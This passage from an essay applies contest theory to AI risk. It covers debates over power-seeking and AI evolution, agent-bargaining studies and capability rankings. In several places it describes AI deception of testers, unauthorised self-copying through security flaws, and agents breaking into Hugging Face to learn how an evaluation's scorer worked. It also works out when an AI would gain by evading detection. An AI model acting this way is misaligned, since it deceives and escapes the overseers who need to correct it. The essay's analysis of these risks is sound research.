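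Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts how many possible sets of goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter one of three other states and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18.

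Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three states outside it, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 97 percent of the possible reward orderings. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad says that a sophisticated agent might well see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. If so, we can infer little about what an agent would do from the number of states in a model.

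Developers also don't pick an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Someone could write down preferences that rank robbing an old lady above helping her, but Thorstad's upbringing made him unlikely to hold them. Training might similarly make dangerous goals unlikely in an AI. His criticism leaves the alarm without a general proof, although a specific training process could still produce a system with a dangerously low w. The criticism also provides no evidence that w will be high enough, so reassurance would require other evidence.

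### Breeding and wild evolution

If AIs did evolve as animals do, much of Drexler's argument would fail. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. Selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants survive and reproduce. He expects AI development in a competitive market to supply all three.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek as a result. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. They therefore call current AI systems domesticated, but stress that this does not make them safe. An army could breed AIs for lethality,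 as people have bred dogs to fight.

An AI that understood how developers were selecting it could hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what needs explaining. For selfishness to evolve, it would have to grow over many generations of AIs without the developers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not cover other ways deceptive AI could arise, such as an AI acquiring an unwanted goal in a single round of training.

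In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Szathmáry is linked to the origins of contest theory through Maynard Smith, with whom he wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026).

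Boudry published a critical commentary in the same journal, and the three answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), arguing that even breeding can go wrong. Developers can test a complex AI only by observing its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also face a trade-off between making a system useful and keeping it controllable. Deception could give an AI leverage over people and help it gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, including one in which models exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. They say this self-copying did not result from evolution but could make evolution possible, and they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

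Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders also selected by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He argues that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction, whereas a deployed language model gains nothing for its own future by deceiving anyone. He also warns that excessive caution harms people, citing deaths from air pollution where public fear held back nuclear power. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

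Boudry is probably right about an individual model answering questions. But over a series of models, deception could affect which ones survive. If developers keep the versions that pass their tests and discard the others, a version that misleads the testers has a better chance of influencing its successors, even without having that as a goal. Whether this happens in practice depends on how often developers catch the misleading versions.

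Regulators would struggle to use either side's categories as they stand. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the line between breeding and an open ecosystem will be hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Which parts of contest theory apply depends on the outcome of this dispute. As long as developers control reproduction, AIs have no evolved reason to want resources, so any case for alarm has to be based on their tasks and training. If AIs began to copy themselves and compete for computing time and money, selection would favour those that acquired more of both. Their strategies would become more like those of animals, which tend to avoid fights where they would lose more than they gain. But people own the computers and the money, so such AIs would also have a more reliable motive to take things from people. Boudry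 mentions that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, which is some reason to expect that humans would survive, though not that they would do well.

### What happens when unequal agents bargain

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers a small test of who gains from a mismatch between current AI agents. Language models haggled over cars, electronics and property, one as buyer and the other as seller, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The strong agent was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models.

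Weak sellers facing a strong buyer took in 9.5 percent less on average than strong sellers did, and GPT-3.5 took in 14 percent less. Weak buyers paid strong sellers about 2 percent more than strong buyers did. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit could be much larger. For example, a seller whose goods cost 80 and normally sell for 100 makes a profit of 20, which would fall to 10.5 if the price were 9.5 percent lower. The comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the models are now old.

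The weaker agents did not always give up as quickly as contest theory predicts. Some weak buyers, especially the smaller Qwen model, kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. Several models also told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. An animal that showed its opponent how much it was prepared to lose would be at a similar disadvantage.

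*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the agents' bargaining positions instead of their ability. Some had a good alternative if talks failed and little time pressure, while others had a poor alternative and a pressing deadline. The models largely ignored the difference. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when their position was strong than when it was weak, although a better alternative should make them concede less. The reassurance that AIs will avoid unprofitable conflict depends on their weighing their options at least as well as animals do. These models didn't, though more capable ones may.

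Some evidence suggests that ability also reduces waste. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most capable tier of models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 91 percent for the least capable tier. These figures measure the total gain, which can grow even while one side's share shrinks.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a test with real people and possessions. The company gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then traded on their behalf with no human intervention. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

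For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

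The people with the weaker agent mostly failed to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey in this pilot study of Anthropic's own staff measured what the people noticed, so it doesn't show whether the Haiku agents recognised that they faced a stronger opponent.

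The stronger side's gains in this market were limited because nobody could seize anything and an agent could always refuse to trade. Still, it gained without a fight or a threat. In the contest models, a weaker side gives way because it can see that it would lose, but here the weaker side accepted worse prices without its owners knowing that their agents were weaker.

Undetected losses also weaken deterrence between equals. Suppose people can impose a penalty of 20 whenever they notice that an AI has taken something worth 10, and they notice with probability n. Taking is then worth 10 − 20n to the AI on average, so the penalty deters it only if people notice more than half the time. An AI that could keep n below one half would gain on average by taking, even from people fully able to punish it.

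People may also hand over a resource willingly. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This doesn't show that any AI wants money, but a capable AI with an expensive goal could use persuasion instead of force. That makes violence less likely, because persuasion avoids the risk of injury and retaliation, but it also makes people less certain to keep what they have. Drexler has a related worry that if developers select systems for pleasing people, the systems will become good at giving people what they appear to want, to their lasting harm.

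In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident does not test contest theory, because Hugging Face did not at first know that it had an opponent, so it could neither yield nor decide to fight. We also cannot compare wide and narrow gaps in strength using a single case.

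### Whether one AI stands far above the rest

How much other AIs could restrain a strong one depends partly on how closely they match it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 figures, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model with a 7-point lead would lose it in about six months if its developer made no progress and a rival improved at that rate.

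The lead can change sooner than that. On 7 September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on its index, with 53 points each. By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

These scores give no sign that one system far outmatches all the others. But they are an imperfect guide to fighting ability, because that would also depend on how much computing power an AI controlled and which other systems it could get into. Frequent changes at the top might even give AIs a reason to accept limits on what the strongest can take from other AIs, though not from people, since the current leader could be one of the weaker AIs within a year.
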